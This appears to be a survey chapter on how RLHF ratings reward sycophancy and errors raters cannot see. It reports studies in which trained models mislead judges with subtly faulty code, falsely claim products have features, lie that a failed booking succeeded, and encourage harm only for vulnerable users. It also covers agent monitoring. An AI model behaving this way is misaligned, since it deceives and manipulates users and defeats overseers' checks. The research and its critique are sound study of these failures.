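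Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it needs to be before it answers. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, which is worse than the 0 for "I don't know". At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

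They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guesses. Their argument shows the best strategy under a given scoring system, but it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from tests and how much from raters.

### Rewarding an honest number

A threshold tells a model when to answer, but a developer can also reward it for stating its exact confidence. Suppose the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is:

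−(c − outcome)²

The squared error is called the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the stated confidence is c, the average score is −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c², which is highest when c = p. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average of −0.21 and claiming certainty gives −0.30. A rule that gives the best average score for honest answers is called a proper scoring rule.

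If a rater likes confidence, the rule would no longer reward a model for stating its true chance of being right. Suppose the rater adds a bonus of b × c, where c is the stated confidence. The best confidence to state is then p + b/2, up to a limit of 1, where p is the model's chance of being right. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the model does best by claiming 80%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a bonus and raters usually react to wording rather than a number. But it shows that, with such a bonus, even a model that knows its exact chance of being right would learn to overstate it.

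Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it states 100%. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.3 in both cases. The new reward still encourages the model to guess, but also to state honestly how likely the guess is to be right.

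The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of scoring rule matters. Another proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so its penalties have no limit. If developers add that rule to the reward for correctness, a model can sometimes get a higher average reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores exactly 0. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt averages less than 0 when its chance of being right is below about 65%. With the Brier score, an honest attempt averages p², where p is its chance of being right, so it never averages less than a deliberately wrong answer.

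Damani and colleagues report that the combined reward improved calibration on standard question sets without reducing accuracy, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. *RL-ARC*, a method published in October 2026, builds on the same reward and also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

These rewards need a reliable record of which answers are right. A program can check answers in mathematics, but for advice or explanations a developer might have to use raters' verdicts. The model would then learn to predict whether raters will find an error, not whether there is one. In Hosking's experiment, crowd workers found factual errors in 4.3% of the responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. A model rewarded on the workers' verdicts would score best by claiming to be about 96% sure that such responses had no factual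 errors, when the true figure was closer to 80%.

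## When raters cannot check the answer

Raters may want the correct answer and still be unable to recognise it. Anyone can look up in a minute whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but finding the bug in a long program may take an hour and require skills the rater lacks. Such a rater can judge only whether an answer looks correct, so training rewards answers that look correct, even if they are wrong. This can happen even if raters have no preference for answers that agree with them or sound confident.

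### Why the errors that remain are the ones raters miss

Suppose raters reject every wrong answer whose error they can see and approve all other answers, right or wrong. An approved answer earns 1 more reward than a rejected one. The table shows how training to the exact solution at β = 5 would change a model's answers on two invented tasks.

| | Easier task, before | Easier task, after | Harder task, before | Harder task, after |
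|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 83% | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong, error hidden | 10% | 17% | 30% | 74% |
| Wrong, error visible | 40% | under 1% | 60% | 1% |
| **Approved by raters** | **60%** | **over 99%** | **40%** | **99%** |

Raters can't tell correct answers from those with hidden errors, so training makes both more common in the same proportion. On the easier task, training works fairly well. On the harder task, accuracy also rises, but three-quarters of the answers are still wrong, and raters approve nearly every answer. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had almost mastered the task.

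The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. On the easier task it rises from 20% to 97%, because training has removed the errors that raters used to catch. A higher rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has got worse, so researchers also have to measure accuracy.

### More approval, but no more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both on two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

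The team hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python programming experience to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Most people take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so three minutes was enough to check a quotation or two but not to read the whole passage.

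For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments for particular answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, and the two-test rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did.

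| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases, and in one the judges ended up wrong more often than chance. The judges had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. In general, the trained models' wrong answers were more coherent, and their faulty programs were harder to read and failed less obviously.

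The researchers also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute over the missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious weakness in the reading results, which they found in the experiment's code. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the story it was about. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of the story, and GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Neither the reward models nor the model in training could learn much about correctness, so the model in training could earn more reward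 only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and changed the prompts. With these changes, training on a general reward model raised accuracy to about 70%. They did not repeat the human judging or test the other reading reward. Because they changed several things at once, their result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

Their online post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. The team had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. It also said that many developers have to shorten inputs. Real raters often judge without reading the source, but Wen's judges could open the passage, and the paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, but few readers would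 notice that the story is missing. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence about training in which the reward model lacks the information needed to check an answer, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The programming result holds up better. Training cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two easy tests, not from ratings. The result shows that a model rewarded for passing the checks people usually make can learn to write faulty programs that pass people's own checks. A reward model trained on ratings of programs might behave differently.

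All the models in the original study had about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might solve more of the problems, as on the easier task in the first table, or it might make errors that are harder to find. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Does "mislead" imply intent?

Wen and colleagues use "mislead" to describe the effect on the judges, and call the behaviour unintended because the developers did not ask for it. They did not test whether the model aimed to deceive people. Training can produce the same pattern without such an aim, as it does in the invented example just by making approved answers more likely. For most of the reading questions, the model hadn't seen enough of the story to know the answer, so it can't have been concealing it.

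The team also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method was almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but hardly better than guessing on the model from their own experiment. That model's activations may have contained no sign that its programs were wrong, or the method may have been unable to find one.

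### When claims part from a model's own estimates

Researchers need some estimate of what a model treats as true to distinguish a mistake from a disregard for the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attempted to make this distinction in *Machine Bullshit*, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made with indifference to its truth.

In their main experiment, a shopping assistant saw a table of product features while the customer saw only prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the table said about the cheapest product. This is how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

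| Information in the table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row is the most striking because the assistant had access to the correct information but contradicted it two times out of three.

The researchers also asked the model directly, as a yes-or-no question, whether the product had the feature. They took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p, and recorded its claim to the customer as y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Their Bullshit Index measures how far the two are unrelated:

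index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to half the features it is asked about and 10% to the rest. If it claims only the likely ones, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims all the likely ones and 80% of the unlikely ones, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score 0, because the index measures indifference to belief, and the model's claims would still depend on its beliefs.

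After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts but not much more confused about them.

The count of false claims is stronger evidence than the index. The belief question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model had to guess when the table didn't specify a feature. The researchers acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The index is also unreliable when claims hardly vary. If every product in a test has a fault and a model admits it every time, the correlation is undefined, and a single random slip can push the index close to 1. The paper reports 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o from a test in which every scenario included a known drawback, so those scores don't establish that the two models are indifferent to truth. The correlations printed beside them are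 also ten times too large to fit the formula, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

An AI judge flagged more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) in replies after RLHF. When people looked for the same faults in replies from another test, they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The judge's labels matched the majority view of ten people in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the fault. If people can't agree on whether a reply is misleading, even after reading a definition, raters are unlikely to penalise it consistently.

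The ratings used to train these models came from a larger language model, not from people. According to the team's earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), the larger model played the customer and rated each conversation before finding out whether the purchase was suitable. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from a rater that can't see the facts, but not how often human raters would reward the same claims.

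### More time, better sources and hindsight

One way to help raters recognise correct answers is to give them more time. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can settle such questions if they have time to read. But if raters spent fifteen minutes on each answer instead of three, each judgement would cost about five times as much.

Expertise helps only if raters have time to use it. Wen's programmers knew Python, could run the code and had ten minutes, but still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Access to sources has a similar limit, because raters have to suspect an error before they search for it. Hosking's crowd workers had instructions to check facts and still missed most errors in assertive text.

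*RLHS* tests another remedy, showing raters the consequences of an answer before they rate it. The simulated customer chose a product, learned whether it had the required feature, and then rated the assistant. The researchers scored each outcome as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight ratings, but the average outcome fell below zero with immediate ratings and rose with hindsight ratings. The team also reports better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with real people.

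In a shop, a program can look up the consequence of an answer in the product table. Someone who asks about a historical event or a long-term investment may not discover a mistake for years, if ever, and a program could not simulate the consequence without already knowing the correct answer.

### Critiques written by a model

Checking a fault someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list an answer's flaws and gave them critiques written by a language model. Raters found more flaws with the critiques, in about the same time, and gave the answers lower ratings. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used.

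Most of the additional flaws were minor, though raters also found more serious ones. Raters improved most at noticing what an answer had left out and only modestly at noticing inaccuracies. They need the most help with accuracy, so the benefit was limited. The critique model was also trained on data from the same pool of raters, so it may miss some of the same flaws they do.

OpenAI's researchers later trained models to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that, on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code, although that number is hard to interpret without knowing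 how many responses the models examined.

These critics introduced a new kind of error by sometimes reporting bugs that did not exist. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug. A rater working alone catches 8 and approves all the good programs, which makes 12 mistakes. With a critic, the rater catches 16 but wrongly rejects 10 good programs because of invented bugs. The rater now approves only 4 faulty programs but makes 14 mistakes overall. In OpenAI's study, contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone while reporting fewer imaginary ones, so people filtered out some of the false alarms.

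OpenAI trained the critics with RLHF too. If raters can't tell a real bug from a plausible invented one, training could reward critiques that merely sound right, and the critic would then have the same problem as the model it checks. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested such help on errors that are hard for people to spot, although Saunders and colleagues did. A critic that works well on ordinary mistakes may do worse on the ones that remain after a model has been trained on raters' scores.

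### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to search the whole source. Chandna and colleagues describe an earlier debate experiment, which Wen's team drew on, where judges who couldn't read the whole story had a tool that showed whether each quotation appeared in it. The tool made invented quotations easy to catch, but a genuine quotation taken out of context could still mislead judges unless the opposing model pointed that out and they understood the objection.

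*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether debate, or methods that break a task into smaller parts, would work on research tasks with no clear test of success. The crucial flaw in a research project may lie in a series of reasonable-looking choices rather than in one passage that a judge can check. Two skilled debaters could then leave the judge no better informed about which choices mattered.

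### Judging long tasks from a report

AI agents now carry out tasks with many steps, such as changing a large program or collecting information from dozens of websites. A person who looks only at the end often sees a summary and the finished product but not the steps in between. If an agent writes the same report whether or not it ran a test, a rater who reads only the report must give both runs the same score, so training can't favour the run that included the test.

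Recent studies suggest that more access to the work isn't always enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but missed silent defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed those defects, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied considerably between tasks but their confidence hardly changed, so a developer could not have used it to decide which verdicts to trust.

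Even researchers can struggle to decide which verdict is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a technology company imagined returning to a task an agent had completed and judged whether its output was correct. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient" was also a reasonable answer for several examples, and they revised the list of acceptable answers before analysing the results. Raters would have to guess in such cases if the rating form offered only "correct" and "incorrect".

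There is still little evidence about very long tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards, and 12 of them worked for the same company. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a more direct test of systems that monitor agents over long runs. It measures whether a monitor can find important choices that the agent did not show the user and point to evidence that the user can check. Such a monitor could help raters more than a longer report would, if it finds the choices that matter and raters open the evidence.

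## When users give the ratings

Developers also collect ratings from the people who use their models. A user can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, or pick the better of two replies. These ratings cost almost nothing, and they come from the person who knows what the question meant. But users, unlike contractors, have no rubric and no duty to check facts. They may approve a false claim about the Great Wall because they took the reply on trust.

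Users also have a stake in the reply. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister may hope to hear that the sister started it.

Few users rate a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta study by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports that users of the company's chatbot gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

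### What silence does to the ratings

A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single reply, because the user never sees the alternatives the model might have written. The Bradley-Terry formula requires pairs of replies, so a developer may instead train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. The outcome then depends on how the developer treats users who don't give a rating.

In this invented example, 2,000 users who believe the Great Wall claim each get one of the two replies.

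| | Agreeing reply | Correcting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 20 | 8 |
| Thumbs-down | 2 | 10 |
| No rating | 978 | 982 |

If the developer counts only the users who pressed a button, the odds of a thumbs-up are 10 to 1 for the agreeing reply and 0.8 to 1 for the correction. With the logarithm of the odds as the reward, the false reply scores 2.53 higher, and training at β = 1 would raise agreement from 30% to 84%. If the developer instead counts silent users as not having given a thumbs-up, as Meta did with its hearts, the gap is 0.93 and agreement rises to 52%. Either way, a few dozen users decide the outcome, which would be the same even if most of the 982 silent users had been grateful for the correction.

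Asking users to vote between two replies provides the comparison that rating a single reply lacks. But voters still have a stake in the answer, which may be why Chatbot Arena's visitors so strongly favoured replies that agreed with invalid moral claims.

### What users know that raters don't

Han and colleagues argue that conventional RLHF serves preferences that researchers define, and that contract raters may not share the goals of ordinary users. Users know whether the code ran, whether the recipe suited the family and whether a reply to bad news sounded cold. A cluster of thumbs-down ratings can also reveal a problem that wasn't in any rubric.

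To test the idea, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different weight on hearts, and randomly divided Meta's users among the three.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
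| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts means roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

Users were twice as likely to give a heart to a message containing "bye" as to the average message, so the model learned to say "bye" more often. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

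Han and colleagues show that user ratings contain information about what people enjoy, and that developers can train models on it. They don't report whether the cheerful versions agreed with more false claims. They recommend using the heart score only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the score alone mostly captures a positive tone.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

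The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well. However, none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

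The trial was poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs ratings and choices between replies, so people who reward flattery in the training data would probably reward it again in the trial.

OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, longer post listed more causes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

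Adding a reward can weaken an existing one. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting the user 0.5 higher than agreeing, and the thumbs reward scores agreeing 1.0 higher than correcting. If thumbs have 20% of the total weight, the combined reward still favours correction by 0.2. At 40%, it favours agreement by 0.1, although the primary reward model has not changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

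People outside OpenAI could see how the model behaved but couldn't establish why. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model endorsing harmful and delusional statements, and many users complained. But nobody outside the company could see how much weight each reward had or retrain the model with the thumbs data left out. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, attributes the problem to overtraining on thumbs ratings, but it takes that diagnosis from OpenAI, so it isn't independent confirmation. The blogger Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". The second has more detail but reports no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had the data to judge, but nobody has tested it publicly.

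Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first post, the company had promised to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain how it would measure that.

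### People rate the model that takes their side more highly

The GPT-4o case leaves open whether users in general prefer sycophantic advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often finished models side with the user, then tested whether users prefer such advice in three experiments (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026).

The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. In a second set, people described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

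On ordinary requests for advice, human replies affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The rates for advice and for harmful acts count only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly disapproved. For a typical model, most replies did neither, so the rates cover only 885 of 3,027 replies on advice and 1,432 of 6,560 on harmful acts.

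In the experiments, some participants got replies that affirmed their actions and others got replies that disapproved. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The table shows the average effect of affirming replies, compared with disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

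| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, named source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict. Telling them that a reply came from a person rather than an AI also made no significant difference to their judgements, although they trusted the supposed human more.

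Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the affirming model more, and in the live chat they were about 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", and people who mistake flattery for a neutral opinion have no reason to mark it down.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people feel guilty. In the live chat, the model had only one side of each conflict, so some of the people it affirmed may have been right. All participants were in the United States, and the researchers measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

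The preference still gives developers an incentive to make models affirming. Each participant saw only one model, as a user pressing thumbs-up does, so none had to choose between flattery and candour. Those who saw the affirming model gave higher ratings. If a developer trained on ratings like these, affirming replies would earn more reward and become more common. The developer would also gain from users who came back. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models in this direction, but their experiments did not examine any company's training data. A developer could also collect the same ratings and use them only to find faults.

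### Thumbs on real conversations

Anthropic's data show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

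The share was still above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the model. It fell well below average where users had acted on the model's advice in ways that went against their values. Those conversations often contained signs of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message Claude had drafted. Users evidently gave lower ratings to advice when they could see it had gone wrong.

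A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not show the same strong preference. The researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite these problems. Choosing from more replies did not change the share of troubling ones much. This suggests that the ratings behind a standard reward model differ from raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, though the reward model also did little to discourage the behaviour.

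The thumbs figures are correlations. Users rated conversations they had chosen to have, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

### A model that learns whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety.

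In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

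In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Each user had a short description, and those of the minority implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when the minority were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

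The exact solution for reward training helps to explain why a small group can have this effect. Training adjusts the policy separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the model sees about the user. Suppose a policy encourages harm 5% of the time. For 2% of users, the reward for encouragement is 2 points higher than for good advice, and for the rest it is 2 points lower. A larger β means a stronger push towards reward. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of encouragement by e^(5 × 2), or about 22,000, for the small group and divides them by the same factor for everyone else. The policy would encourage harm almost every time with the small group and almost never with anyone else. The overall rate would fall from 5% to about 2%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the model had become safer. If the policy could not tell the groups apart, the majority's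 ratings would remove the behaviour almost entirely.

General tests can miss the problem for the same reason. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model on Anthropic's 2023 sycophancy tests or on a test for toxic language.

Contract raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, are an exception because their messages can reveal something about them.

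Using simulated users limits the finding considerably. Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward harm, and they gave the chatbot clues that separated the two groups. They acknowledge that one of their other scenarios, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do when some users reward harm and the chatbot can recognise them, but not how many real users do so or whether real conversations contain clear enough clues. The researchers did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to harmful replies.

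### Ratings given after the advice has been tried

Users know more about how good advice was once they have acted on it. A developer could therefore wait to ask for the rating until the user has bought the product, sent the message or given the talk.

In their study of a shopping assistant, Liang and colleagues ran a small version of this test with 200 people. Participants asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Half the participants used a model trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on ratings given in hindsight. Simulated customers had supplied both sets of training ratings.

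| Training ratings | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The models' first ratings were almost identical and only their second ratings differed, so a trial that relied on the first ratings would not have detected the difference.

But the delay in the experiment was artificial. Participants learned the outcome straight away from a product table and had spent no money of their own. A real developer would have to wait days or months and then persuade people to return and rate a conversation they might barely remember. The few who replied could be even less typical than those who press thumbs-up. Luck would also affect the ratings, since a user might rate reckless investment advice highly because it happened to make money.

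In the Anthropic data, most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still held it and expressed no regret, so asking them later might not have changed their ratings. A user who is told by a model that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may repeat the claim to an audience, get applause, and later give the reply five stars. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the person harmed may be a friend who never receives an apology and has no way to rate the advice.

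A developer could measure whether users come back rather than ask them for ratings. Meta found that users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later. But Cheng's participants were also more willing to return to the model that affirmed them. Training for return visits could therefore reward the same flattery as training on immediate ratings, though more slowly.

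## Changing what the ratings reward

Developers can change how people rate responses, correct the reward that the ratings produce, replace raters with a written standard, or let a program check the answer. Each can make a model agree with fewer false claims, but some can also make it dispute true ones, which is worse if most users are right.

### Getting more raters to check

In the Great Wall example, 45 of 100 raters look up the claim, and the false reply earns 0.20 more reward than the correction. If 60 looked it up, the false reply would earn 0.41 less (ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41). Training at β = 5 raises agreement with the false claim from 30% to 54% when 45 raters check, but would cut it to about 5% if 60 did.

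The same increase has almost no effect if few raters check to begin with. Going from 10 checkers to 25 still leaves a gap of 1.10 in favour of the false reply, and the trained policy would agree about 99% of the time. Strong training amplifies the majority's preference, so most of the benefit comes as the share of checkers passes one half.

Suppose a judgement takes four minutes and checking adds six. If 100 raters make one judgement each, the total is 670 minutes when 45 of them check, 760 when 60 do and 1,000 when all do. Going from 45 to 60 adds 13% to the time, so a developer with a fixed budget would collect about 12% fewer comparisons. That is probably a good trade, since Aouad and colleagues found that each extra comparison adds less than the one before.

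The example assumes that everyone who checks finds the right answer. Hosking's crowd workers were told to look facts up and still missed most errors in assertive text, so a developer would have to plant known errors to find out whether a new instruction works. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes asking raters what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. That isn't enough either, because a rater who believes the Great Wall claim will see nothing wrong with a reply that repeats it.

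### Keeping the prompt's author out of the rating

If people favour replies that share their own mistakes, developers should avoid having users judge answers to their own prompts. In the earlier example of this conjecture, 90% of users who believed the Great Wall claim chose the false reply, compared with 55% of independent raters. At β = 5, training on the users' votes would raise agreement with the claim from 30% to more than 99%, while training on the independent raters' votes would raise it to 54%. Using independent raters helps a great deal, but agreement still rises because most of them haven't checked the claim.

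Outsiders also have to guess what the user wanted, and may have to read a stranger's private conversation to do it. The benefit is still an untested prediction by Shapira and colleagues.

### Sorting comparisons by whether the user is right

A developer can also look for the problem in ratings it already has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, what it is about and how open to disagreement the user seems, then changing how much each group counts in training. Their own grader sorted 41,783 interactions this way, so the sorting can be automated.

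The balance matters because even raters who always choose correctly can teach a reward model to favour agreement if most users are right. Suppose the user is right in 900 of 1,000 comparisons. If the developer counts each of the other 100 comparisons nine times, answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user win equally often, and the reward model can predict the raters' choices only by learning which claims are true.

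Reweighting can't correct mistaken ratings, though. If raters prefer the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 when the user is wrong, even a reward model that can detect false claims will learn to reward agreement with them, and giving those comparisons more weight only strengthens that preference. Someone has to check the facts and judge the comparisons again. An audit makes this practical by identifying the 100 comparisons to recheck.

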